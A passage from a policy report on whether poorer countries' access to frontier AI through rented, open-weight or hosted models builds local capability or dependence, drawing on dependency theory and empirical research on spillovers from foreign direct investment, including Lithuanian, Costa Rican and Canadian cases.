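# Does Access to Frontier AI Build Local Capability or Lasting Dependence?

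## The proposals, and what counts as capability or dependence

International AI benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to widen access across borders to the economic and social gains from AI. Most countries have no company that builds the most capable AI systems, so their governments must get the technology from abroad, whether they pay for it or receive it as aid.

A ministry in such a country has roughly four options. It can rent a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The supplier keeps the model on its own computers, and the ministry's software reaches it over the internet through an API (application programming interface). The ministry can also use a model with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds. It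 can host a data centre to bring compute into the country, meaning the specialised chips and surrounding facilities that companies use to train and run AI models. Or it can pay for technical training. A health ministry might have a working chatbot within weeks if it rents, but see no results for years if it pays for degrees. However, the supplier can shut off the rented chatbot, while graduates who stay in the country can keep working without the supplier.

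Economists have studied a version of this choice for decades in research on foreign direct investment (FDI), in which a foreign company owns or controls a business in the host country. A car maker that opens a plant abroad may teach local workshops to make parts to a tighter standard, and the workshops then sell better parts to all their customers. This is a spillover, a productivity gain that local firms get from the foreign company's presence without paying its full value. The car maker may instead import its parts and managers and teach nobody. Economists call an operation an enclave when it buys, hires and shares knowledge so little locally that few skills pass to the host economy. The outcome depends partly on the host's absorptive capacity, the existing knowledge that lets a firm or country recognise, take in and use knowledge from outside. A workshop where nobody can read technical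 drawings gains little when a foreign customer supplies one. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) made a similar point about AI, saying that open access has to come with the local capacity to use it.

### What there is to share, and why anyone would share it

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts the proposals by what is shared. Under resource sharing, countries receive the inputs to AI development: compute, technical talent, data, and information about how developers train their models. For instance, several states could pool computing power, as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN. Access sharing covers finished systems, which people reach through applications, APIs or openly released models, perhaps at lower prices in poorer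 regions. The third approach is to share financial proceeds, such as a portion of company profits or tax revenue. The ministry's rented and downloaded models both count as access sharing, while its data centre and training budget count as resource sharing.

Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarizing the GovAI report, judge that money gives recipients the most flexibility of the proposals but may do little to help them take part in AI development. One recent proposal for raising money is a tax on the use of AI. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that countries that host chips and model companies can set tax rates on them, while countries that rent chips from abroad will fall behind unless a usage-based tax benefits both groups. Such a tax could pay for many clinics, but it would not make a country's engineers more capable unless the government spent the revenue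 on them.

Dennis and colleagues also find three motives behind the calls for sharing, and a programme can succeed by one and fail by another.

The first motive is economic growth and development. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and the world is on course to meet only 17% of the targets in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals by 2030. A donor with this motive should measure incomes, output, patients treated and children taught. By these measures, a programme that gives farmers better advice and raises their yields has worked, even if it relies on a foreign model.

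Technological self-determination is a more demanding aim. Dennis and colleagues define it as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technologies independently, in line with its people's values, needs and interests and without undue outside influence or control. UN India's *AI explained* points to a similar aim when it lists the infrastructure, education, expertise and institutions that countries need to govern and deploy AI "on their own terms". Judging whether a country has achieved this requires looking at what its own people can build, change, inspect and refuse, because higher yields do not show it.

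A state with leading AI companies may also share access for geopolitical reasons, whether to win allies, gain market share from a rival, get help enforcing export controls, or draw other countries into safety agreements. It will measure success by contracts and signed agreements. Clare and colleagues point out that such a state may see a recipient's dependence as an advantage, because dependence gives the state influence.

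Suppose a government with leading AI companies subsidises ten years of API access for another country's schools, on condition that the schools use a single company's cloud. Exam results improve, which satisfies the development agency, and the company now holds the market, which satisfies the foreign ministry that paid for the scheme. But nobody in the recipient country has learned to run or replace the system. Dennis and colleagues warn of conditions like this one, and of terms that forbid a recipient to develop competing models. They add that a supplier state could renege, which could leave a country that had planned around the benefit more vulnerable than before it was offered. An assessment of whether benefit sharing "works" therefore needs to specify for whom and by which measure.

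### Four levels of capability

From here on, "capability" means what local people and institutions can do with AI themselves. The following scale is original to this report.

- *Use.* People get reliable work out of a model that somebody else built and operates. A district nurse who checks a drug interaction with a chatbot, and knows when to doubt the answer, is at this level.
- *Adapt.* Local developers change a model, or build software around it, to suit local needs. A university team might take an open-weight model and train it further on court judgments in the national language.
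- *Run.* Local engineers keep a model working, secure and up to date on machines they control, as when a hospital network serves an open-weight model from its own computer room.
- *Train.* Local researchers build a model from the data up. The South African company Lelapa AI did this with InkubaLM, a case that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) describes: Lelapa assembled 2.4 billion tokens (word fragments) of text in five languages, trained a model with 0.4 billion parameters and kept ownership of it.

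The top level covers a very wide range. Dennis and colleagues put some of the largest known training sets at more than 15 trillion tokens, over six thousand times as much text as Lelapa had. Training a small model well is a real skill, but it is far from being able to build a frontier model.

Countries also do not always climb the levels in order. A country can have a laboratory that trains models and a civil service that hardly uses them. Even the lowest level is out of reach for many people. According to Dennis and colleagues, about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of people were online in 2023. Running a model is easy to overlook because it sounds like maintenance. *Technological Dependence* (1976), a report by the secretariat of the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), observed that in industrial technology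 the skill gap between rich and poor countries tended to be sharpest at the "down-to-earth level". Some developing countries had plenty of engineers with degrees but too few people who could operate and mend equipment, because those skills come from practice.

The word "themselves" in the definition matters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* also describes a model for reading fetal ultrasound scans. Hospitals in Egypt, Uganda, Ghana, Malawi and Algeria collected images from 120 patients, and researchers in Barcelona used them to test a method for adapting the model to new hospitals. The hospitals took no part in the design, training or analysis, and all the computing took place in Spain. African patients may benefit, but the hospitals gained nothing at the adapt level of the scale above, even though adaptation was the project's purpose. The project resembles a copper-mining enclave, in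 that the hospitals supplied the data and others did the skilled work.

### Two tests

We will judge each route mainly by what the country could still do if the supplier left (the withdrawal test) and what it can do now that it could not do before (the gain test).

The withdrawal test measures dependence, which here means relying on a supplier whose withdrawal would cause a large loss that the user could not quickly make up. Heavy use alone is not dependence. A user's fallback, the best alternative it can switch to if a model or supplier becomes unavailable, largely determines how dependent it is. A tax office that answers a million queries a month through one company's API, but could move to another company's within a week, is not very dependent on its supplier. If its records, staff habits and software are all tied to one company's cloud, the same move might take years. How likely a supplier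 is to leave is a separate question, but the withdrawal of models in June 2026 shows that it is a real possibility.

The gain test requires an accurate baseline from before the programme began. Dennis and colleagues record that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries by January 2025. They also list redundancy among the objections to benefit sharing, because markets may spread much of the benefit without help. A programme that gives accounts to people who could already open one adds little except the discount, though the discount is a gain for those who couldn't afford the full price.

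Capability and dependence can rise together, as Lelapa illustrates. It trained InkubaLM on eight high-end graphics processors, using free Azure cloud credits that Microsoft could withdraw. Lelapa does well on the gain test because it has a model that performs comparably to larger ones on the reported tasks, a curated body of text, and staff who have done the work once. It would keep all of that if the credits ended, but it would have to find other computing power for the next model, and its venture funding gives it only some protection. It would be odd to call this a failure, since without the credits Lelapa might have been less skilled as well as less dependent.

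Adoption has the same effect, though less obviously. The more useful a system becomes, the more a country loses if access is withdrawn, so dependence can grow because the programme is succeeding. A country that uses no AI would lose nothing in the withdrawal test. Low dependence therefore cannot be the only goal, and the two tests should be used together.

### Everyone depends on someone

UNCTAD's 1976 report distinguished mutual reliance from harmful reliance, which runs one way and turns into subordination. That distinction still holds. Britain may rely on France for wine while France relies on Britain for whisky, and both are better off.

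No country can currently be self-sufficient in AI. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025), written by two Accenture employees in a personal capacity, notes that the United States gets critical minerals for chips from overseas partners, China relies on American semiconductor technology, and the European Union relies on American cloud companies. But these dependencies are unequal. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the leading AI systems, according to preliminary findings from the UN's scientific panel on AI, reported in The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). A country that has something its supplier badly needs can threaten to withhold it. Most poor countries have little such leverage in AI, so the quality of their fallback if they lose access matters more.

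Governments often propose "sovereign AI", a loose label for national control over some or all of the data, models, compute and rules behind AI. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and so to keep control over them. By this definition, a country can have considerable sovereignty while still buying a lot from abroad. Belli calls full self-sufficiency "a logistical impossibility for most countries" and recommends that governments manage their dependence openly.

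Singh and Sengupta treat how much dependence to accept as a planning problem. A government divides a budget among data, compute, models and norms (the local languages and values that systems should respect). Spending *x* on data or compute yields a capacity of 1 − e^(−*ax*), which starts at zero and flattens out towards one. The parameter *a* stands for absorptive capacity and competent execution. One unit of spending yields a capacity of 0.86 if *a* is 2, but only 0.39 if *a* is 0.5. Control over models gets a bonus proportional to data capacity multiplied by compute capacity, so a new data centre brings almost none of that bonus in a country with no usable data.

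The government also chooses a degree of openness *O*, between 0 (isolation) and 1. Openness brings benefits of *g* ln(1 + *kO*), which tail off, and exposure costs of *pO*, which do not. With α as the weight on sovereignty and λ as the government's sensitivity to risk, the best choice between the two extremes satisfies

(1 − α)*gk* / (1 + *kO*) = λ*p*.

A government should open up until the weighted benefit of a little more openness equals the weighted harm from the added exposure. Whenever (1 − α)*gk* is larger than λ*p*, the best level of openness is above zero, and some dependence is worth accepting.

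The model is a useful corrective to all-or-nothing talk, but it can't show whether access to foreign AI builds local capability, because sovereignty in it depends only on what the government spends. Foreign technology can enrich or endanger a country in the model, but its spillovers count only as a general benefit of openness and never raise local capacity.

### Dependency theory and the trade economists' reply

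Development economists long disagreed about whether countries learn anything from foreign technology. *The Structure of Dependence* (Dos Santos, 1970) is the classic statement of one side. Dos Santos, a Brazilian economist, wrote that in a dependent relationship the dominant country can expand on its own, while the dependent country can expand only as a reflection of that growth. Earlier forms of dependence had rested on colonial trade and on foreign-owned mines and plantations, some of them enclaves that bought their supplies abroad. After the Second World War, a technological form became dominant. Local industry needed modern machines, and large foreign companies held the patents. These companies either charged royalties or, more often, brought the machines in as their own investment, sometimes using equipment that their home factories were replacing. Their profits then left the country,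 which ran short of foreign currency and had to invite in more foreign capital.

Dos Santos backed this with US figures for Latin America. Between 1946 and 1967, about $5.4 billion of new direct investment came in from the United States and about $14.8 billion in profits went back, or $2.70 out for every dollar in. The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes profits from investments made long before 1946 and leaves out whatever the businesses added locally in wages, taxes, output and skills.

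UNCTAD's version of the worry applies more easily to AI. Foreign companies chose techniques and products, and people in poor countries lived with the consequences. Contracts might forbid a buyer to export goods made with the licensed know-how, or require it to buy machinery from a named firm. The machinery requirement is similar to a clause tying a ministry to one cloud provider. The report also described a loss of initiative, in which a country used to imitation lacks the confidence to challenge imported technology even where it has the technical ability.

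Many governments had tried to escape dependence through import substitution, using tariffs or import bans to shelter domestic manufacturers. Anne Krueger, in *Trade Policy and Economic Development* (1997), recalls that a broad consensus once supported this policy and that economists' ideas have changed radically since the 1950s. Trade economists replied that protection also keeps out knowledge, because imported machines embody other countries' research and firms that trade abroad see better methods. Sebastian Edwards, in *Openness, Outward Orientation, Trade Liberalization and Economic Performance in Developing Countries* (1989), built a growth model in which a country's trade policy affects its ability to absorb technical progress from abroad, and found that economies with less distorted trade grew faster.

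That is a strong answer to anyone who wants to shut out foreign technology, but a weaker one to UNCTAD, which accepted that imported technology had sped up growth. A country can get richer without gaining capability if it relies on imported machines that nobody there can design or repair. The dependency theorists explained well how foreign companies kept control, but they said much less about why some host countries learned from those companies anyway. Explaining that requires looking inside the host economy, at the firms that supply the foreign companies and the people those companies hire.

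## How skills pass from foreign investors to local firms

A multinational, a company that operates in at least two countries, can affect a local firm by buying from it, selling to it, competing with it or exchanging workers with it. Economists call gains to its local suppliers backward spillovers, gains to its local buyers forward spillovers and gains to its local competitors horizontal spillovers. Workers who change jobs can carry skills to any of these firms, although economists usually count their effect as horizontal. A multinational benefits when its suppliers improve and loses when its competitors do, and most of the evidence fits these incentives.

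### The four channels

Suppliers learn from the help multinational customers give them and from having to meet those customers' requirements. Javorcik (2004), in *Does Foreign Direct Investment Increase the Productivity of Domestic Firms?*, describes a Czech firm that made aluminium castings for the car industry. After it signed its first contract with a multinational, the customer's staff visited for two days a month to improve its quality control. The firm then used the same methods on production lines for other customers, and made fewer defective parts. Other multinationals offer no training but require punctual delivery or an international quality certificate, which forces the supplier to reorganise. A big order can also raise a supplier's productivity without any learning, because it spreads the cost of buildings and machines over more output.

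Multinationals may take back much of what local suppliers gain through the prices they pay them. Alfaro-Ureña, Manelici and Vasquez (2021), in *The Effects of Joining Multinational Supply Chains*, surveyed 58 multinationals in Costa Rica and 106 of their local suppliers. Of the multinationals, 69% said they gave new suppliers explicit support, but only 44% of suppliers recalled getting any. More than two-thirds of the suppliers that got help said the customer expected lower or unchanged prices in return. Most of the suppliers interviewed in person had at some point sold to a multinational at a loss, often in their first deals. A supplier that makes little or no profit on these sales may still gain capability, because it keeps what it learned.

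Suppliers as a group can lose business too. If a multinational takes market share from local manufacturers, those manufacturers order fewer parts, and the multinational's own orders may not make up the difference. In *Foreign Direct Investment and Productivity*, a literature review for the World Bank, Saurav and Kuo (2020) note that in theory the net effect on suppliers can be positive or negative.

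Buyers gain when a multinational sells them a better or cheaper component, machine or service than they could get before. A ministry that rents a foreign AI model is in this position. Some multinationals also train their buyers, but Saurav and Kuo describe this as rare. The new input may be too advanced or too expensive for local firms, and a multinational that has pushed out its local rivals can charge more for it. Javorcik suggests that foreign owners who buy a local supplier may upgrade its products and raise its prices, so customers pay for features they can't use. The most encouraging evidence for buyers comes from telecommunications, finance and transport. Saurav and Kuo report that manufacturers consistently became more productive after reforms opened these basic services to foreign investors. However, researchers usually can't separate the effect of foreign ownership from that of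 the extra competition.

Local competitors can take a multinational's product apart, copy its management methods or buy from suppliers that it has already improved. Competition may also push them to cut waste. But the multinational has a strong incentive to prevent them from learning, and it can use patents, secrecy and high pay to do so. It also takes customers, which can lower a local firm's measured productivity even if its workers know as much as before. Suppose a local bottler has fixed costs of $100,000 a year and spends another $1 on each bottle. At 100,000 bottles a year, each costs $2 to make. If a foreign rival takes half its sales, each costs $3. In a World Bank survey in Latvia that Javorcik cites, 14% of local firms said they had learned about new technologies from foreign firms in their sector, while 29% said they had lost market share to them.

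Workers who leave a multinational can teach local firms practices that outsiders cannot see. A manager who has spent five years inside one knows how it schedules production and why, and takes that knowledge to the next employer. But Gorodnichenko, Svejnar and Terrell (2014) point out in *When does FDI have positive spillovers?* that local firms become less efficient if their best employees leave for foreign ones.

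Evidence on pay suggests that foreign firms often keep their staff. *Wages and Foreign Ownership*, a comparison of Mexico, Venezuela and the United States, found that foreign investment was associated with higher wages in all three countries. In Mexico and Venezuela, only the foreign-owned firms paid more, whereas in the United States wages at domestic firms rose as well. If many trained workers had been moving to Mexican and Venezuelan firms, those firms might have raised pay to attract them. This evidence is indirect, because a few experienced managers could change a local firm without affecting its average wage. Most studies of spillovers do not track individual workers. Some researchers instead use foreign firms' share of a sector's employment, which Saurav and Kuo consider an imperfect measure, partly because it tends to rise and fall with foreign investment in general.

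### How economists measure foreign presence

Most research since the early 2000s has asked whether local firms are more productive where there is more foreign ownership around them. Havranek and Irsova (2011), in *How to Stir Up FDI Spillovers?*, give the usual regression, which in slightly simplified notation is

ln *P* = *h* × Horizontal + *b* × Backward + *f* × Forward + controls + error.

*P* is the productivity of a local firm, usually the output it gets from a given amount of labour, capital and materials. The three measures of foreign presence run from 0 to 1. The researcher estimates the coefficients *h*, *b* and *f*. If *b* is 0.1, a ten-percentage-point rise in foreign presence among the industries a sector supplies goes with about 1% higher productivity in that sector.

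Horizontal presence is the foreign-owned share of a sector's output. Javorcik weights each firm's output by its foreign shareholding. If a half-foreign-owned firm makes 60% of a sector's output and the other firms are entirely locally owned, the sector scores 0.3.

Backward presence requires a national input-output table, which records how much each industry sells to every other. For sector *j*, the formula is

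Backwardⱼ = Σ *s*ⱼₖ × Horizontalₖ,

where *s*ⱼₖ is the share of sector *j*'s output that goes to industry *k*, and the sum covers every industry except *j* itself. The shares leave out sales to final consumers. Suppose packaging makers sell 40% of their output to the food industry, which is half foreign-owned, and 60% to industries with no foreign owners. Packaging then scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2. If foreign investors raise their share of the food industry to three-quarters, the score goes up to 0.3, even if no packaging firm has changed anything.

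Forward presence measures the opposite link, from foreign suppliers to local buyers. Javorcik calculates it by multiplying the share of a sector's inputs that comes from each supplying industry by the foreign share of that industry's output. She leaves out goods that foreign firms export, because local buyers don't use them.

### Losses in Venezuela, gains in Lithuania

Aitken and Harrison, in *Do domestic firms benefit from foreign direct investment?*, followed more than 4,000 Venezuelan firms from 1975 through 1989. Earlier studies had often compared industries at a single date and found that those with more foreign investment were more productive, but this could be simply because multinationals pick productive industries. By following the same plants over time, Aitken and Harrison could see what happened to locally owned plants as foreign investment grew.

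Those local plants became less productive. The published version, *Do Domestic Firms Benefit From Direct Foreign Investment?*, found that plants with more foreign equity were more productive, although this result was robust only for small enterprises. After accounting for the losses at local plants, the net effect was quite small, and joint ventures appeared to capture all of the gains. Aitken and Harrison argued that local plants became less productive because they lost customers and had to spread their fixed costs over fewer sales.

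Javorcik suspected that economists had been looking for spillovers in the wrong place, because they mostly studied foreign investors' local competitors. She used annual survey data from Lithuania for 1996 to 2000, which covered firms producing about 85% of each sector's output, and her sample had between 1,918 and 2,711 manufacturers a year. She compared changes in firms' output with changes in foreign presence, accounting for each firm's inputs. Using changes removes the effect of fixed advantages, such as a good location. She also corrected for firms buying more inputs when they expect to do well, which can distort productivity estimates.

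Firms produced more from the same inputs when foreign ownership grew in the industries they supplied. A rise of four percentage points in this foreign presence was associated with about 15% more output. Firms with foreign competitors showed no clear gain. For firms that bought from industries with foreign ownership, the estimated effects were mostly negative, though often too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

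The 15% figure calls for caution. Average backward presence in Lithuania rose only from 3.6% to 8.1% over the period, and even the most exposed industry reached only about 17%. Applied to a ten-point rise, the estimate would imply roughly 40% higher output, which few economists would believe as a general rule. The data also cover only 20 industries, and every firm in an industry has the same backward presence, so the thousands of firms provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. Javorcik adjusted her margins of error for this, but she had only five years of data.

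Five years may be too short to judge how foreign investment affects competing local firms. Javorcik found gains for these firms when she compared 1996 with 2000, but she warned that this test used few observations. Gorodnichenko and colleagues cite a study of Czech and Russian industry in which foreign presence at first harmed local competitors in both countries. The harm faded and eventually became a benefit in the Czech Republic, but it grew in Russia, where local firms fell further behind. One possible reason is that the Czech Republic had a more open economy and stronger rule of law.

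### What the averages show

By 2011, Havranek and Irsova had collected 1,205 estimates of how foreign presence affects the productivity of local competitors, from 52 studies covering 45 countries. After they removed six extreme values, the average coefficient was −0.002. This means a ten-percentage-point rise in foreign presence was associated with a 0.02% fall in competitors' productivity, which is effectively zero. When they gave more weight to the more precise estimates, the result was a 0.17% gain, still far below the 1% they treat as the smallest effect worth attention.

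Competitors can gain or lose even though the average effect is zero. Estimates for individual European countries range from clearly negative to clearly positive, and studies of China disagree widely. *On the Estimation of Cross-Firm Productivity Spillovers with an Application to FDI* (2023) found a modest gain among Chinese makers of electrical machinery between 1998 and 2007. At the median, a ten-point increase in foreign shareholding across all firms raised a firm's productivity by 1.4% through its own foreign investors and by another 0.4% through what it learned from other firms in the industry.

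Havranek and Irsova (2011), in *Estimating vertical spillovers from FDI*, gathered 3,626 estimates of how foreign investment affects local suppliers and buyers. They found publication bias in journals, which tended to select large estimates, but not in working papers. They also found that flaws in the statistical models made the reported effects too small. After they corrected for both problems, the average gain to suppliers was large enough to matter economically, while the average gain to buyers was statistically significant but small.

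Later work mostly supports the result for suppliers. Saurav and Kuo's review describes the gains to suppliers as large, the evidence on buyers as mixed, and the effect on competitors as insignificant or sometimes negative. It also notes that most of the research covers manufacturing in middle-income countries. Much less research covers services or low-income countries, especially those in Africa, which limits how far the findings apply to the countries that most need outside technology.

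Urata and Baek (2025), in *Technology Spillover and Absorptive Capacity of Firms and Countries*, used World Bank surveys from 107 developing countries to widen the coverage. Their results depend heavily on the method. In a simple regression, competitors lost productivity and neither suppliers nor buyers gained. They prefer a second method, designed to deal with the possibility that foreign firms go where productivity is already high. It uses the time that managers spend on regulations to predict foreign presence, then relates only the predicted part to productivity. With this method, suppliers and buyers gained, and there was no clear effect on competitors.

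The second method works only if red tape affects a local firm's productivity solely through foreign investment. That is hard to accept, because a manager who spends a day a week on permits has less time to run the factory. The data also cover each firm at only one point in time, so Urata and Baek could not compare the same firm before and after a foreign company arrived. Their study provides only tentative evidence that the pattern extends to poorer countries.

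*Superstars or Super-Villains?* (2025) examines unusually large and successful firms in Indonesia, both foreign and domestic. Suppliers and buyers of the foreign firms became more productive, while competitors showed no significant change. But the study questions whether foreign ownership is the cause, since large domestic exporters take part in the same global supply chains and could plausibly pass on similar skills.

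### What a correlation cannot show

All of these regressions measure productivity, which can rise without any learning. Havranek and Irsova warn that economists use the word "spillover" too freely, because the coefficient combines learning with the effects of competition. They add that even a large positive estimate doesn't necessarily justify subsidising foreign investors. A supplier can become more productive because a customer taught it something, because bigger orders kept its machines busy, or because the threat of losing the contract made everyone work harder. The distinction matters for local capability because, if the customer left, the supplier would keep what it had learned but lose the gains from bigger orders.

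The direction of causation is also uncertain. Foreign investors might move into industries whose local suppliers are already improving, which would produce a positive coefficient even without a spillover. Comparing changes over time, as Javorcik did, removes fixed differences between firms but doesn't rule out that investors chose industries where suppliers were already improving.

The measure of exposure also ignores differences between firms in the same sector. In the packaging example, every packaging firm scores 0.2, whether it sells everything or nothing to a foreign food company. Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues tested the sector-level measure in Costa Rica, where they had data on which firms sold to which. It predicted less than 1% of the real links between local firms and multinationals. They suggest that this may explain why estimates for suppliers vary so much from study to study.

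Gorodnichenko and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using surveys from 17 formerly communist countries in which firms reported their own share of sales to foreign companies. Selling to foreign firms raised a local firm's efficiency. Buying from foreign firms or competing with them helped only older firms and firms in services. These survey answers measure contact with foreign firms more directly than industry averages do, but they don't show what happened to a firm when the contact began.

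### Following the invoices in Costa Rica

Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues could see when a Costa Rican firm first sold to a multinational, because firms there must report to the tax authority every business partner with whom they trade more than about $4,200 a year. The researchers linked these reports from 2008 to 2017 with company tax returns, payroll records and data on foreign ownership. They found 3,697 local firms that first sold to a multinational between 2010 and 2015. These firms had 17 workers on average, compared with 481 at the multinationals. The first sale was worth $62,400 on average and made up 19% of the supplier's sales that year.

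The researchers then tracked each firm for several years before and after that first sale. They compared it with firms in the same narrow industry and province that had started supplying multinationals earlier, had not yet started or never did. Before the first sale, future suppliers were not growing faster than the others. Four years afterwards, their sales were 33% higher, they employed 26% more workers and their productivity was 4 to 9% higher, depending on the estimation method.

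A supplier's sales to its other customers are the most useful evidence for judging dependence. In the year of the first sale to a multinational, those sales fell by 19%, apparently because small firms could not expand fast enough to serve both. This left suppliers more exposed to the multinational's departure. Four years later, their sales to other customers were 20% above the starting level, and they had 31% more business customers. The link with the first multinational lasted only 2.8 years on average, so many suppliers had probably stopped selling to it by then. They had not simply switched to other multinationals, which accounted for about 6% of their sales. On the whole, these firms pass the withdrawal test because they kept growing with customers unconnected to the first multinational.

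To check whether any large new customer would have brought the same gains, the researchers matched firms that made a first sale to the government, a large domestic firm or a domestic exporter with similar suppliers to multinationals. The gains from these other customers were smaller and had disappeared by the third year. This is good evidence that multinationals give suppliers something beyond a large order, although it fits poorly with the evidence from Indonesia, which suggests that big domestic exporters can play the same role.

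A firm might also win a contract because it was about to improve anyway. Costa Rica's trade promotion agency runs a matchmaking programme that scores local firms and gives multinationals a shortlist, so the researchers could compare winners with close losers. There were only 31 such winners, but the results were in the same direction, as were those from three comparisons that matched all suppliers with similar firms. The gains also remained when the researchers dropped every supplier that had recently hired a new manager, or a worker straight from a multinational, so hired-in experience does not explain most of the gains. This test doesn't measure how much former multinational employees help other local firms.

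In the survey, 62% of suppliers reported widening their range of products after their first contract with a multinational, half reported improving their management, and 44% reported hiring more highly skilled workers. One owner compared it to being thrown into water and having to learn to swim. Suppliers said that a better reputation also helped, since other customers took the contract as a sign of quality. The tax records cannot separate the effects of reputation from those of new skills.

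The records contain no prices, so some of the measured productivity gain could reflect higher profit margins, although the researchers found no sign that average margins rose. The study also measures gains to the firms that won contracts. If these suppliers took customers from other local firms in the same industry, the country gained less than the suppliers did, and comparing the suppliers with those firms would overstate their progress.

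Some suppliers learned much more than others. Manufacturers had the largest productivity gains, while service firms and retailers gained about half as much and farms gained nothing. Suppliers gained more if the multinational's industry relied heavily on the kind of input they sold. All of the gains went to firms whose first sale was larger than the median. Suppliers learned more from smaller foreign operations than from larger ones, possibly because a very large company can easily buy elsewhere and has less reason to invest in a local supplier.

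### Which firms are able to learn

Economists have two opposing intuitions about the technology gap between foreign and local firms. A local firm that is far behind has more to learn, but it may be too far behind to use what it sees. Havranek and Irsova found that the second effect dominates among competitors, and that the gap was the most important of the nine conditions they examined. Widening the gap by one standard deviation lowered the spillover coefficient by 0.158, which means a ten-percentage-point rise in foreign presence would leave competitors about 1.6% less productive than the same rise would in a country with the narrower gap. Among suppliers and buyers, they likewise found the largest gains where investors had only a slight technological edge.

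Their measure is crude, however. For competitors, they used the difference in income per head between the host country and its investors' home countries. Countries with a wide income gap also tend to have worse roads, courts and schools, any of which might be the real obstacle. Studies of individual firms give less consistent results. Gorodnichenko and colleagues note that two research teams reached opposite conclusions from the same British plant data. In the 17 countries they studied themselves, being far behind reduced the gains only for some groups of firms, and investors from advanced economies brought no larger or smaller gains than others. In Costa Rica, suppliers gained more from multinationals based in richer and better-managed countries.

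The Costa Rican result may be compatible with the others. Multinationals choose their suppliers, and they are unlikely to choose a firm that is too far behind. Once chosen, the supplier gets specifications, visits and complaints that show it what to fix. A local firm that competes with the multinational has to work out the same things from outside, so being far behind should hurt it more.

Ownership appears to matter for a similar reason. Across the studies of competitors, the spillover coefficient was 0.144 lower for wholly foreign investments than for average investments. In Lithuania, suppliers gained from foreign projects with a local co-owner but not measurably from wholly foreign ones, although the contrast was weaker when Javorcik looked at domestic firms alone. Whether the foreign side held a majority made no difference, which suggests that the local partner's contacts mattered more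 than its control. In the Latvian survey, more than half of the partly foreign firms bought their inputs locally, compared with 9% of the wholly foreign ones. Forcing investors to take a local partner might not produce the same result, since companies with the most advanced technology tend to prefer full ownership to protect it.

Absorptive capacity also seems to take different forms for suppliers and competitors. Competitors gained more in countries where more people went on to higher education, both in Havranek and Irsova's analysis and in Urata and Baek's survey data. For suppliers and buyers, Urata and Baek found no significant effect of higher education, but firms with their own training programmes or a recognised quality certificate gained considerably more. Urata and Baek suggest that technical training helps firms take in outside technology more than advanced education does. That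 fits UNCTAD's 1976 point about the shortage of practical skills.

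## Why foreign investment becomes an enclave, and what has prevented it

Local suppliers gain on average when multinationals arrive, but some foreign operations still become enclaves. Most researchers attribute this to what the host country lacks, above all firms that know enough to supply the investor and learn from it. A rival explanation is that investors tend to stay with business partners they already know. The difference matters to a government with a limited budget, because training local firms makes sense if they are not yet good enough but will achieve little if investors never consider them.

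### Knowing enough to learn

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) set out the reasoning behind the usual explanation in *Absorptive Capacity*. They argued that a firm's absorptive capacity comes largely from what it already knows about related subjects. They started from how individuals learn. People remember new ideas by linking them to familiar ones, so those who know more learn faster. In one study they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who began with LISP. But people who stop practising one kind of problem before they have mastered it carry little over to the next.

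A firm's absorptive capacity also depends on how its people work together. One engineer may follow foreign research and explain it to everyone else, but colleagues who lack the basics will not understand. It also helps if staff know who has which skills, inside the firm and outside it.

Much of this capacity is a by-product of doing the work. Firms that do their own research make better use of other people's, and firms that manufacture a product are better at spotting ways to improve how it is made. A country that imports finished technology and does none of the work therefore misses the practice that would help it learn from later imports. Cohen and Levinthal warn that a firm that neglects a field early may be unable to develop it later.

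Other researchers have applied the idea to foreign investment, and much of their evidence fits. Saurav and Kuo report that suppliers with larger operations or better-qualified managers gain more from foreign investment. But this correlation doesn't show whether such firms gain more because they understand more or because multinationals are more willing to deal with large, well-run companies.

### Staying with familiar partners

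In *Missed Connections*, Samford, Breznitz and Murphree argue that researchers have paid too much attention to host countries and too little to how multinationals choose their suppliers. A manager sent abroad to open a factory doesn't know which local firms deliver on time, what their real costs are or whether their quality will hold, and finding out is slow and expensive. Her company already has suppliers at home that it trusts, with standards and shipping arrangements in place. The safe choice is to import parts from them or persuade them to build a plant near the new factory.

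Once established, the enclave tends to last because every completed order adds to the trust between the factory and its old suppliers. A local firm must be better by enough to justify the cost and risk of switching, and it has few chances to show that it is. In a World Bank paper that Samford and colleagues cite, only half of foreign subsidiaries reported having a formal way to find capable local suppliers.

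Their best example is Canada, where it is hard to blame the enclave on a lack of skills. In 1965 Canada and the United States signed the Auto Pact, which was meant to bring American car production to Canada and improve Canadian parts makers. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler expanded in southern Ontario, close to their Michigan headquarters and in a similar culture. By the late 1970s the value of their car exports from Canada had grown nearly tenfold. But the companies' American suppliers followed them and took over the parts business, while Canadian firms made simpler components for those suppliers. The carmakers did not even know about some Canadian parts firms that were successful globally.

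Samford and colleagues find the same pattern in China's Pearl River Delta. Throughout the 2000s, Taiwanese electronics companies there bought only the most basic components from local firms. Many of the apparently local firms that sold them more valuable parts were Taiwanese or other foreign companies that had registered in China to avoid red tape. Delta, a large Taiwanese manufacturer, pressed its existing suppliers to move to the region.

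They also point to two recent factories in the United States: a South Korean battery plant in Georgia and a plant in Arizona built by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The battery plant imported its components from its usual suppliers, and the suppliers that followed TSMC to Arizona were Taiwanese. This evidence is thin because it comes from 2021 news reports, published before TSMC had moved its equipment into the building.

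Samford and colleagues took all of these cases from earlier studies or the press, choosing them to illustrate an argument. The cases show that enclaves can form even where local firms are capable, but not how often this happens. The paper calls the enclave the "default" outcome, which seems too strong given how many small Costa Rican firms have become suppliers to multinationals.

### What each explanation predicts

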